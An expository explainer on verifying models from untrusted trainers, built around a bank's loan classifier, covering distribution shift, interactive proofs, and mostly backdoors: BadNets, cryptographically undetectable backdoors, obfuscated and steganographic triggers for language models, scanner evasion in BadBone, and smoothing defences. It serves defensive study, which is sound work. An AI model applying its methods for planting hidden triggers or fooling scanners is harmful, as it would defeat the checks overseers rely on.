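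The last column concerns how regular the losses were. On a plot of each model's original score against its new one, the points lie close to a straight line, so the original score predicts the new one well. The bank could look for a similar pattern by testing several suppliers' classifiers on both the register and its own applicants. If the others also lose about seven points, the trainer's explanation becomes more believable, but if they lose only one, the bank has a reason to investigate.

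An unusual score would not prove that a trainer had made a false report. Three of the models did much better on SQuAD's public development set than their official test scores would predict, and their makers turned out to have trained on that set. But XLNet, the top-ranked model, lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times questions, substantially more than models with similar official scores. Differences in character encoding did not explain the loss, and as far as anyone knows, XLNet's makers had done nothing dishonest.

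The pattern was looser when somebody chose the inputs to cause errors. Miller and colleagues also tested the models on passages with an added misleading sentence, using whichever of up to five versions hurt each model most. A straight line then accounted for only 72 or 73% of the variation (the paper gives both figures). Unlike natural shift, the attack hurt some models much more than others. A dishonest trainer also chooses where its model fails, so the bank should not expect that model to follow the trend of honest ones. This evidence all comes from question-answering models built by 2020, and loan classifiers may behave differently.

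### A disputed medical model

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records software company Epic, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured how often the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

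The sample was far too large for chance to explain the gap. But when the team also counted scores from the first three hours after the onset of sepsis, the result rose to 0.80, well inside Epic's range. Such late scores are of little use to a doctor, so the lower figure is more relevant to a hospital, but it doesn't show that Epic's figure was false. Different patients, a different definition of sepsis or a different rule about timing could each have produced the gap. A verifier would need Epic's definitions and its test patients to find out which did.

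### Why methods for handling shift do not catch a dishonest trainer

Engineers have good methods for dealing with shift, but these take for granted information that a dishonest trainer can make up. Reweighting is a clear example. To estimate how the classifier would do in the named population, the bank gives each of its own test cases the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{named}}(x)}{P_{\text{bank}}(x)}$$

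In the earlier example, a self-employed applicant gets a weight of 0.10/0.45 = 0.22 and a salaried one 0.90/0.55 = 1.64. The weighted accuracy comes to 95 percent. This supports the trainer only if 10 percent of the trainer's population really was self-employed, and the bank got that figure from the trainer. A trainer with a true score of 88 percent could look at the bank's results, work out which mix would have given 95 percent, and claim to have used it.

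Reweighting can fail even when all parties are honest. Miller and colleagues tried to predict the models' losses on Reddit by reweighting the original questions to match the new mix of answer types, such as names, numbers and places. This predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the real loss was 14 points. The features they measured did not capture what made Reddit difficult.

Drift monitoring compares each week's applications with a baseline and raises an alarm when they differ. If the trainer supplies the baseline, it can choose one that differs from the bank's applicants, then use the alarm to blame the classifier's errors on drift. Even with an accurate baseline, an alarm shows only that the applicants have changed, not that the change caused the errors. Monitoring is still useful for spotting problems after the bank has measured the classifier's accuracy itself.

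Robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the worst population within some chosen range, but the trainer does the training and usually picks the range. Kumar and colleagues offer a guarantee that the bank could apply to a finished model. The bank adds random noise to each input before the model sees it. For one common kind of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift that alters inputs by $\varepsilon$ on average changes the model's accuracy by at most

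$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \text{erf}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. If inputs move by a tenth of $\sigma$ on average, accuracy falls by at most 4 points. This holds even when an adversary chooses the shift, as long as it stays within the limit and leaves the labels alone. Concept shift is therefore outside the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only if the starting figure is true. If the reported figure is 95 percent but the true one is 88 percent, the bank will expect at least 91 percent after such a shift when it can be sure of only 84 percent. Like every method in this section that works with averages, the guarantee can also miss a trainer who makes the model fail on a few rare inputs.

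### Interactive proofs of a model's quality

The bank could ignore the trainer's population and ask only whether the classifier is good for its own applicants. Accuracy is easy to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 2,000 random cases are enough to estimate the accuracy of any classifier, however complicated, to within 3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. It is harder to know whether 88 percent is good. That may be the best anyone can do if loans are unpredictable, or a competent trainer might have reached 94 percent.

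Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, developed a way for an untrusted trainer to prove that its model is close to the best available. They fix a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers, and write $L_D(h)$ for the error rate of classifier $h$ on population $D$ and $L_D(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest error rate that the class allows. The verifier should accept $h$ only if

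$$L_D(h) \leq L_D(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

The verifier draws random labelled cases from $D$. For the bank, these are past applications with known outcomes. The prover, here the trainer, supplies a classifier and messages supporting it. The protocol must be complete, and it must be sound even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows $D$ perfectly.

If the bank knows in advance that some classifier in the class makes no errors, it can simply accept any classifier with a low error rate on a holdout test. The number of cases this test needs doesn't depend on how rich the class is, while the number needed for learning grows with the VC dimension $d$. The bank can't assume an error-free classifier for loans, because some careful borrowers lose their jobs and default. The trainer therefore has to convince the bank that every classifier in the class makes at least a certain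 number of errors.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues show how this can work for classifiers that use a single cut-off. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "approve anyone who earns more than $t$". The trainer points out two groups:

- 6% of applicants earn less than $20,000 and repaid.
- 6% of applicants earn more than $40,000 and defaulted.

A cut-off of $20,000 or more wrongly refuses everyone in the low-earning group, and a lower cut-off wrongly approves everyone in the high-earning group. No cut-off can therefore have an error rate below 6%, so a trainer's rule with a 7% error rate is within one percentage point of the best. The bank only has to check the two percentages and the 7% on a random sample, without searching for a better rule. A trainer that exaggerates either group's percentage will probably fail this check.

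The paper extends this to classifiers made of $d$ separate cut-offs, for which the trainer supplies $d$ pairs of groups. Checking each pair separately would take a lot of data, so the verifier tests whether the whole list of percentages fits its sample. Ignoring smaller factors, this takes about $\sqrt{d}$ cases, while learning takes about $d$. For $d$ = 10,000, that means on the order of 100 cases rather than 10,000. But the guarantee is weaker, because the error rate may be up to twice the best possible, plus $\varepsilon$.

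A prover can also help when it has a better kind of access to data than the verifier. For one broad class of functions, the prover can request the label of any input, while the verifier has only random examples. The verifier sends the prover inputs to label, including some whose labels it already knows. The prover cannot tell which these are, so it risks being caught whenever it lies.

Verifying a classifier sometimes takes about as much data as learning one. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct a class of classifiers for which the two amounts match up to a logarithmic factor. In the hard case, every correct label is "yes", but each classifier in the class answers "no" on half of the possible inputs. The best classifier is therefore the one that answers "no" to the fewest real cases. To confirm which one that is, the verifier has to use its own data to find out where the real cases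 fall, because the prover's messages cannot replace that data.

Later papers clarified how much data a verifier can save. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that for every class of VC dimension $d$, a protocol that works for all populations requires the verifier to have at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ cases. A trainer's help can therefore reduce the factor of $d$ in the number of cases needed for learning to $\sqrt{d}$ at best. They also gave a protocol for classifiers made of $d$ intervals that needs about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ cases and no longer allows twice the best error. Shafer (2026) sketches this protocol in an MIT lecture, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*. The prover sends a simplified description of the whole population, and the verifier checks it against its own sample. Bun and colleagues reduced the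 number of cases to $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is a tenth of what the earlier interval protocol needs, ignoring constants.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover can use unlimited computation. The apparent conflict with the lower bound probably arises because Gur and colleagues give each input one fixed label, while the hard cases of Mutreja and Shafer have random labels. The bank's situation is closer to the random-label case, because two people with identical applications can have different outcomes. Gur and colleagues regard the model as trivial when the prover has unlimited computation, and devote most of the paper to efficient provers. For example, for functions that depend on only $k$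 of their inputs, their verifier needs on the order of $2^k$ random examples, however many inputs there are.

These protocols cover simple classes, and nobody has yet extended them to the large neural networks that companies sell. Bun and colleagues have a protocol for classifiers made of $k$ rectangles, where a rectangle might be a range of incomes combined with a range of ages. It needs a number of cases proportional to $k^{6/7}$ times a power of $\log k$, and with two features the logarithms outweigh the saving unless $k$ is astronomically large. Mutreja and Shafer suggest proving that a model does about as well as a named training method would on average, a goal that suits real contracts better. *Refereed Learning* (2025) addresses the related problem of judging an opaque model's performance without knowing how anyone trained it.

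Even so, the approach avoids the dispute over distribution shift, because the bank samples its own applicants and the guarantee applies to them. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that a cryptographic proof of the training computation would not give the bank this guarantee, because the trainer could have run the right program on skewed data.

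## Hidden backdoors and the limits of inspecting a finished model

A classifier can be as accurate as its trainer reported and still approve any loan application that carries a secret mark. A holdout test will almost certainly miss such a backdoor. The bank has the weights, so it can also examine the model itself, and researchers have built scanners for this purpose. However, others have proved that no practical scanner can work for certain kinds of model.

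### An early demonstration

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied a client who pays someone else to train a network. The client specifies the network's design and accepts the weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on a validation set of examples the trainer has not seen. The trainer may add training examples, change the settings or write the weights by hand, but must keep to the client's design and so cannot attach a second network that detects the trigger.

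The team first trained a network to read handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above an honest network's, and sometimes slightly below it. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.9% of the time.

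The next experiment used American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the attack was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
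| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The bomb sticker lowered clean accuracy by nearly three percentage points, which a strict client might notice, but the other two barely lowered it. The team also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The validation set did not reveal the backdoor because it contained only clean images. A larger set would hardly help. Suppose one genuine loan application in ten million carries the trigger by chance. A test on 100,000 applications has a 1% chance of including one. Even if it did, the bank would see only one more error among several thousand.

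The backdoor also survived partial retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the team amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before retraining, the backdoored network's scores fell to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger.

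They had found those neurons by comparing the network's internal activity on signs with and without the trigger. The bank could not do this, because it would not know what the trigger looks like.

### A definition of undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues use a definition from cryptography, under which a backdoor is undetectable only if no efficient scanner can find it, including scanners that nobody has invented yet. They point out that if a backdoor only had to get past existing scanners, each new scanner would prompt a new attack.

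The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier $h$. The dishonest one produces a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. Both classifiers answer +1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". With the key, its owner can change an application $x$ slightly into an application $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\|x - x'\| \leq \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

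The limit $\gamma$ keeps the change small. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 when it raises an alarm, and $n$ is the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The term $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. So if an efficient test raises a false alarm on 5% of honest models, it also flags almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, and the bank can't use the result to distinguish between them.

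The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version, which differ in the test's access to the model. In both versions, undetectability is relative to a particular honest training procedure. A backdoored model that looks normal for one procedure might look very odd for another.

### A backdoor that no query can find

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody without the private key can produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many old ones. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the existence of one-way functions.

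The trainer can build a check into the model for a valid signature in unimportant parts of the application, such as the last digits of the requested sum. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer that the key's owner wants. Otherwise, it gives exactly the same answer as the honest model. To see any difference between the two models, the bank would have to forge a valid signature and submit an application containing it.

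Finding the backdoor by guessing is impractical even in a simpler version of the construction, which checks for a secret pattern of $n$ bits instead of a signature. Any given application triggers that backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$. If $n = 40$, a million test applications have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

The signature version also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. A bank clerk who has seen many doctored applications still cannot make another, because old signatures do not help anyone forge new ones. A corrupt loan company could therefore sell approvals one at a time without revealing the secret.

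A bank with the weights still can't find an application that triggers the backdoor, but it may notice that the network contains a signature check, which a loan classifier doesn't need. The construction isn't designed to hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

For the white-box theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of model. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The network approves an application $x$ if the following score is positive:

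$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and $b_i$ is a random shift. The inner product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is found by multiplying each entry of $g_i$ by the matching entry of the application $x$ and adding the results.

A dishonest trainer draws the lists $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, which has a secret direction $s$ for which every $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. If someone adds $s$ to an application, the angle in each cosine shifts by an odd number of half turns. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term in the sum changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval.

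The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is infeasible to solve even for a quantum computer. The problems are estimating the length of the shortest step between grid points and finding a full set of short steps. The second assumption is that the trained network never gives a valid application a score extremely close to zero. This ensures that the backdoor works on every application, but it isn't needed to prove that nobody can detect the backdoor.

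The backdoor stays hidden because the dishonest lists look like ordinary random numbers in every direction except $s$. Along $s$, they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, an arrangement cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In high dimensions there are far too many directions to try, and there is no known shortcut for finding $s$.

The proof shows that any successful scanner could be used to break the lattice assumption. Suppose you are given a set of lists and must decide whether they are honest or contain pancakes. You use them as the hidden layer of a network, train the output weights in the normal way, and run the scanner on the result. The model is honest if the lists are honest and backdoored if they contain pancakes, so a scanner that could tell the models apart could also tell the lists apart. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can do this can also solve the lattice problems.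 Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers have studied them closely because they underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a similar backdoor for networks whose hidden layer uses a different function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Hiding this backdoor depends on another problem that experts believe is hard, detecting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

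### Honest computation with chosen randomness

The trainer tampers only with the random numbers for the hidden layer, so even if the bank demanded a proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data, the trainer could supply a valid proof for a backdoored model.

Disclosing the random numbers would not help either. The bank already has them, since they are the weights of the hidden layer, and the hard problem is telling them apart from honestly generated ones. The bank needs assurance about where the numbers came from. The remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues consider, such as having the verifier supply the random numbers, all prevent the trainer from choosing them freely.

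Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the threat to networks with many layers. Their dishonest trainer also changes nothing except the random numbers for the first layer. The result covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that training never changes, and reduces $n$ numbers to a smaller number $m$.
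- The later layers can stretch or shrink the differences between inputs only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, as in digital images.

This result is stronger than the earlier one in one respect, because it limits every test, even one with unlimited computing power, and needs no cryptographic assumption. If the first layer reduces $n$ numbers to $m$, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate at which a test flags backdoored models can exceed the rate at which it flags honest ones by at most $\sqrt{m/n}$. For a layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, this limit is 0.1, so a scanner with a false alarm rate of 5% would catch at most about 15% of backdoored models. The definition of Goldwasser and colleagues requires a much smaller difference, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a fast test can achieve a difference of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$.

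Their backdoor lets its owner alter any input in a way that should noticeably change the output but leaves it almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. This might let someone defeat a system that compares faces or fingerprints by the distance between outputs. But it doesn't directly provide a way to turn a refusal into an approval, which is what a corrupt loan company would want to sell.

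### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a bank that can only query a model can never rule out a backdoor. For a bank that has the weights, they prove this only for networks with one hidden layer of random features. In their introduction, they conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions, which is a broader claim than their theorems support.

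Most commercial networks differ from random-feature networks because training changes all their layers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* leaves open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof for random-feature networks compares the dishonest weights with the known distribution of honest weights, but nobody has such a description for the weights of a fully trained network. This is an obstacle to proving that a backdoor is undetectable, but it also leaves a scanner without a precise standard for honest weights.

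The white-box backdoor has two weaknesses. Its owner adds the same secret direction to every application, so a bank that had the original and changed versions of one application could recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov and colleagues add that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the backdoor's. If so, the backdoor gives the dishonest trainer no special power over the model.

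The inputs must also be long enough to hold a key. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, in practice, the number of input values, or at least their total length in bits, must exceed the security parameter. A form with an age, an income and a sum of money has much less room than a photograph, though a name and address add some.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be added to any training procedure and remain undetectable in the white-box setting, if the trainer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this honestly, to protect its methods or the privacy of its training data. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so it combines the advantages of the two earlier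 constructions.

This generality depends on strong assumptions. The theorem requires one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and behave identically. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for this obfuscation, but they are far too slow for real models. The theorem also requires honest trainers to obfuscate their models in the same way, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would look suspicious. It doesn't cover a bank that insists on an unobfuscated network.

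Kalavasis and colleagues also adapted their backdoor to language models. Text has no equivalent of the last digits of a number, which an attacker can change without being noticed. The construction therefore assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still reads normally. The owner of the backdoor would rewrite a prompt so that it keeps its meaning but contains the hidden signal. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave others to find out whether practical forms of obfuscation could replace the idealised one.

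Two other papers from 2026 study image classifiers closer to those used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the approach of hiding a faint pattern to pre-trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* gives a proof for an idealised setting. It also reports that defences that examine a model's weights failed in its experiments, but states that it has no proof of full white-box undetectability for the real networks.

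### What practical scanners look for

Some backdoors have been proved undetectable, but a trainer who plants a cruder one may leave traces. Scanners look for these traces in several ways.

Many scanners try to reconstruct the trigger. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, start from the observation that one fixed change rarely turns nearly all the images of one class into another, unless the change is large. A backdoor is an exception, because a small trigger does exactly that. For every pair of classes $s$ and $t$, their scanner searches for the smallest pattern $v$ that moves at least a share $\pi$ of clean images from $s$ to $t$:

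$$\min_v \|v\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{\left|\{x \in D_s : f(x+v) = t\}\right|}{|D_s|} \geq \pi$$

$D_s$ is a set of clean images of class $s$, and $f$ is the classifier. If one pair of classes needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the scanner raises an alarm and outputs that pattern as its estimate of the trigger. Xiang and colleagues report good results for triggers ranging from a single pixel to a faint pattern across the whole image.

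The scanner needs the weights and some clean, labelled examples of every class, but not the training data. It assumes that the attack has one trigger and one target class, and that the trigger is a change too small for people to see. Xiang and colleagues leave visible triggers, such as a pair of glasses on a face, to a separate method. The scanner would also have trouble with the bank's classifier, which only approves or refuses. There would be two ordered pairs of classes to compare, rather than the 90 in a ten-class classifier, which makes it hard to say that either is unusual.

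Neural Cleanse works on a similar principle, but searches for one trigger per output class and calculates an anomaly index. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. ABS first stimulates individual neurons to find any that have a suspicious influence on the output, then tries to reconstruct a trigger that would activate them.

MNTD instead trains many small models, some clean and some with backdoors, and then trains classifiers to tell the two groups apart. This requires no theory of what a trigger looks like, but the classifiers may miss backdoors that differ from the ones in their training examples.

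### BadBone and six published defences

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested these three scanners and three repair methods on a new type of backdoor. The victim downloads a large image model, known as a backbone, and adapts it to a new task by prompt learning. This method keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a border of pixels to put around each image so that the backbone performs the task. The backdoor activates only when an image has both the learned border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square in the corner.

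The attacker does not need to know the border in advance. Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor while repeatedly simulating how a victim would learn a border, using images similar to the victim's. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an adapted, backdoored ResNet50 model put 98.7% of images with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class, compared with 12.4% for an honest model. Without the learned border, the trigger had no more effect on the backdoored backbones than on clean ones.

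The team ran most of the defences on six backdoored models, which combined three network designs with two kinds of attack. A targeted attack is meant to make the model choose one particular class, while an untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong answer.

| Defence | What it does | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs triggers | Passed all six models as clean, with indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
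| ABS | Looks for suspicious neurons | Passed all six models as clean |
| MNTD | Compares the model with known examples | 98–100% of its 50 classifiers flagged the two BiT models, but only 2–40% flagged the four ResNet models |
| NAD | Retrains the backbone on clean data | The targeted attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.1% of the time |
| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor from the weights | Stopped the attack on the one model tested, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
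| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor by retraining | Left the backdoor in the one model tested, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the defences are largely ineffective. That is fair for Neural Cleanse, ABS, NAD and D-BR, but their figures suggest that CLP did better. They count CLP as a failure because it reduced the model's accuracy so much. However, the backdoored model was unusually accurate because it had learned about CIFAR-10 during the attack. In the main experiments, an honestly trained model of the same design scored 54.1% after prompt learning, so CLP left the client only slightly worse off than an honest trainer would have.

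Dormancy may partly explain why the scanners failed, but the tests do not establish this. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* explains that the scans took place while the backdoor was still dormant, and Yang and colleagues also attribute the failures to dormancy. But they ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on the adapted model, with the learned border already in place. Only the white square was missing, and Neural Cleanse and ABS are designed to find such patterns.

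The attack also left signs that a careful client who knew ResNet50's usual scores could notice without a scanner. The backdoored model scored 72.0% on its original task, compared with 76.2% for the genuine model. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, it scored 91.0%, compared with only 51.6% for an honest backbone.

BadBone depends on the attacker knowing roughly what the client will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and the victim then used CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.3% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 11.5%, little better than guessing. The victim must also choose prompt learning and follow the supplier's advice on how to match the old classes to the new ones. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

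### Known triggers and trainers who adapt

A bank that knows the trigger can easily detect the backdoor by adding the trigger to 100 refused applications and counting how many the model now approves. Researchers measure a backdoor's success this way, which they can do because they planted the backdoor themselves. Yang and colleagues could tell that NAD had left the backdoor in place because they knew the trigger was a white square. A bank that applied NAD to a suspect model without knowing the trigger would see only that the model still worked.

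Suppose the people evaluating a backdoor scanner test it on the kind of trigger it was designed to find. A high detection rate shows that the scanner works as intended, but a dishonest trainer can choose a different kind of trigger. Results on familiar triggers are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the scanner would do against a trainer who knows about it.

Besides picking an unusual trigger, a trainer can run scanners on its own model, since most are public, and keep changing the model until it passes. BadBone is only a partial test of this. Yang and colleagues invented a new condition for activating the backdoor, but their training objective included nothing to fool any of the six defences. MNTD caught both BiT models, but a trainer who had seen those results could supply a ResNet instead.

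This makes an alarm from a scanner much more informative than a clean result. If the scanner reconstructs triggers, the bank can add the pattern it found to clean inputs and see whether the answers change. If they do, the bank should still ask how the weakness arose. Xiang and colleagues had to adjust their method for classes that a model naturally confuses, and a real backdoor may come from poisoned data that the trainer used in good faith.

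How little a pass is worth can be calculated. Suppose that 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 30% of those and 5% of honest models. Among the models that pass, the share with a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.70}{0.01 \times 0.70 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.7\%$$

The scan has reduced the risk from 1% to 0.7%. If the trainer used an undetectable backdoor, the scanner flags the model no more often than it would a clean one, so the risk stays at 1%.

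All these tests used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models. The search that Xiang and colleagues use changes an image in tiny numerical steps, which doesn't work for a sentence because text changes only by whole words or characters. A scanner can also check a classifier's possible answers one at a time, but a language model can produce any text, so an inspector first has to decide what kind of harmful output to look for.

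## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Even if the bank cannot detect a backdoor, it may be able to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The bank would apply the defence to every model it buys, without first deciding which ones look suspicious.

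### Averaging over nearby inputs

Smoothing replaces the model's answer to an application with its average answer to many slightly altered copies. Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that some backdoors are undetectable, also analysed this defence. Suppose that the model gives each application a score from −1 to 1, and the bank approves if the score is positive. To smooth the score for an application $x$, the bank:

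1. adds random noise $t$ to the numbers in the application, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$
2. asks the model for its score on $x + t$
3. repeats this with fresh noise and averages the scores.

The average approximates the smoothed model

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \mathbf{E}_t[h(x+t)]$$

where $h$ is the original model. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 queries give the smoothed score to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, however many numbers the application contains.

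For example, a bank might use a classifier that reads only a credit score and should refuse everyone below 600. The trainer plants a backdoor that approves scores between 504 and 506, so an applicant with a score of 500 can get a loan by changing it to 505. The bank smooths the classifier by adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 20$ to many copies of the score and averaging the outputs, counting a refusal as −1 and an approval as 1. Only about 4% of the noisy copies of 505 land between 504 and 506, so the average is 0.96 × (−1) + 0.04 × 1 = −0.92. The average for 500 is also about −0.92, so changing the score doesn't help the applicant.

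Now suppose the backdoor approves every score from 0 to 100, a range with almost no genuine applicants. If the applicant changes 500 to 50, about 99% of the noisy copies stay inside the range, and the smoothed score is 0.98. The trigger still works after smoothing because both the change and the range are much larger than $\sigma$. Such a change would be obvious on a form with one number, but in an image a trainer can spread a large total change over thousands of pixels, so that each pixel changes only slightly.

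Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing limits the effect of any change from $x$ to $x'$:

$$|\tilde{h}(x) - \tilde{h}(x')| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

This bound holds for every model with scores from −1 to 1, however malicious its trainer. But once the change is longer than about half of $\sigma$, the right-hand side exceeds 2, the full range of scores, so the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

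A larger $\sigma$ protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. In the example, an honest applicant with a score of 605 should get 1, but 40% of the noisy copies fall below 600, so the smoothed score is only 0.2. To bound this loss, the theorem assumes that the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing then adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the model's average error, where $d$ is the number of entries in the input. The bank can also measure the lost accuracy by testing the smoothed model on past applications.

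The guarantee is weak for inputs of ordinary size. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which smoothing at most triples an average error of $\varepsilon$, with $L = d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma = \varepsilon d^{1/4}$. For an image with 10,000 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this gives $\sigma = 0.5$. The smoothed score is guaranteed to move by at most 0.25 only if the change to the input is shorter than about 0.03, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. The bound is loose, so smoothing may do better in practice, but the bank could not rely on the theorem here.

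A trainer who knows $\sigma$ can also design the backdoor to survive that much noise. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a damaged copy, would help their signature backdoor withstand noise. The bank might then have to add so much noise to disable the backdoor that the model would be useless on genuine applications.

Smoothing has another weakness, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider fatal against a malicious trainer. Smoothing gives nearby inputs similar answers, but those answers may all be wrong. Suppose the trainer wants a friend to get a loan and makes the model approve everything in a wide region around the friend's application. Nearly all the noisy copies of the application stay in that region, so the smoothed model still approves it. If hardly any genuine applications fall there, the model's measured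 accuracy doesn't suffer.

### Using answers to random inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the model at inputs drawn from the whole population. A trainer can corrupt the model's outputs near one application without being noticed, but corrupting them for a large share of the population would ruin the model's accuracy.

Their method builds on random self-reduction, a way to work out the answer to one question from the answers to random questions. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s, partly to correct faulty programs. Suppose that a program should multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 7 and return the last two digits. It is right for 85 of the 100 numbers, but a dishonest programmer has chosen the other 15, and 12 is one of them. The client can still find the answer for 12:

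1. It picks a random number, say 58, and finds the number that brings the last two digits of the total to 12. This is 54, because 58 + 54 = 112.
2. It runs the program on 58 and 54 and gets 06 and 78.
3. It adds the results and gets 84, which is 7 × 12.

Taken alone, each of the two numbers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, so it has a 15% chance of being a bad input. Both answers are therefore right at least 70% of the time. If the client repeats this 101 times and takes the most common result, the chance that it is wrong is less than 1 in 3,000. The client has to know that the correct function multiplies by some fixed number, but not that the number is 7 or which inputs are bad.

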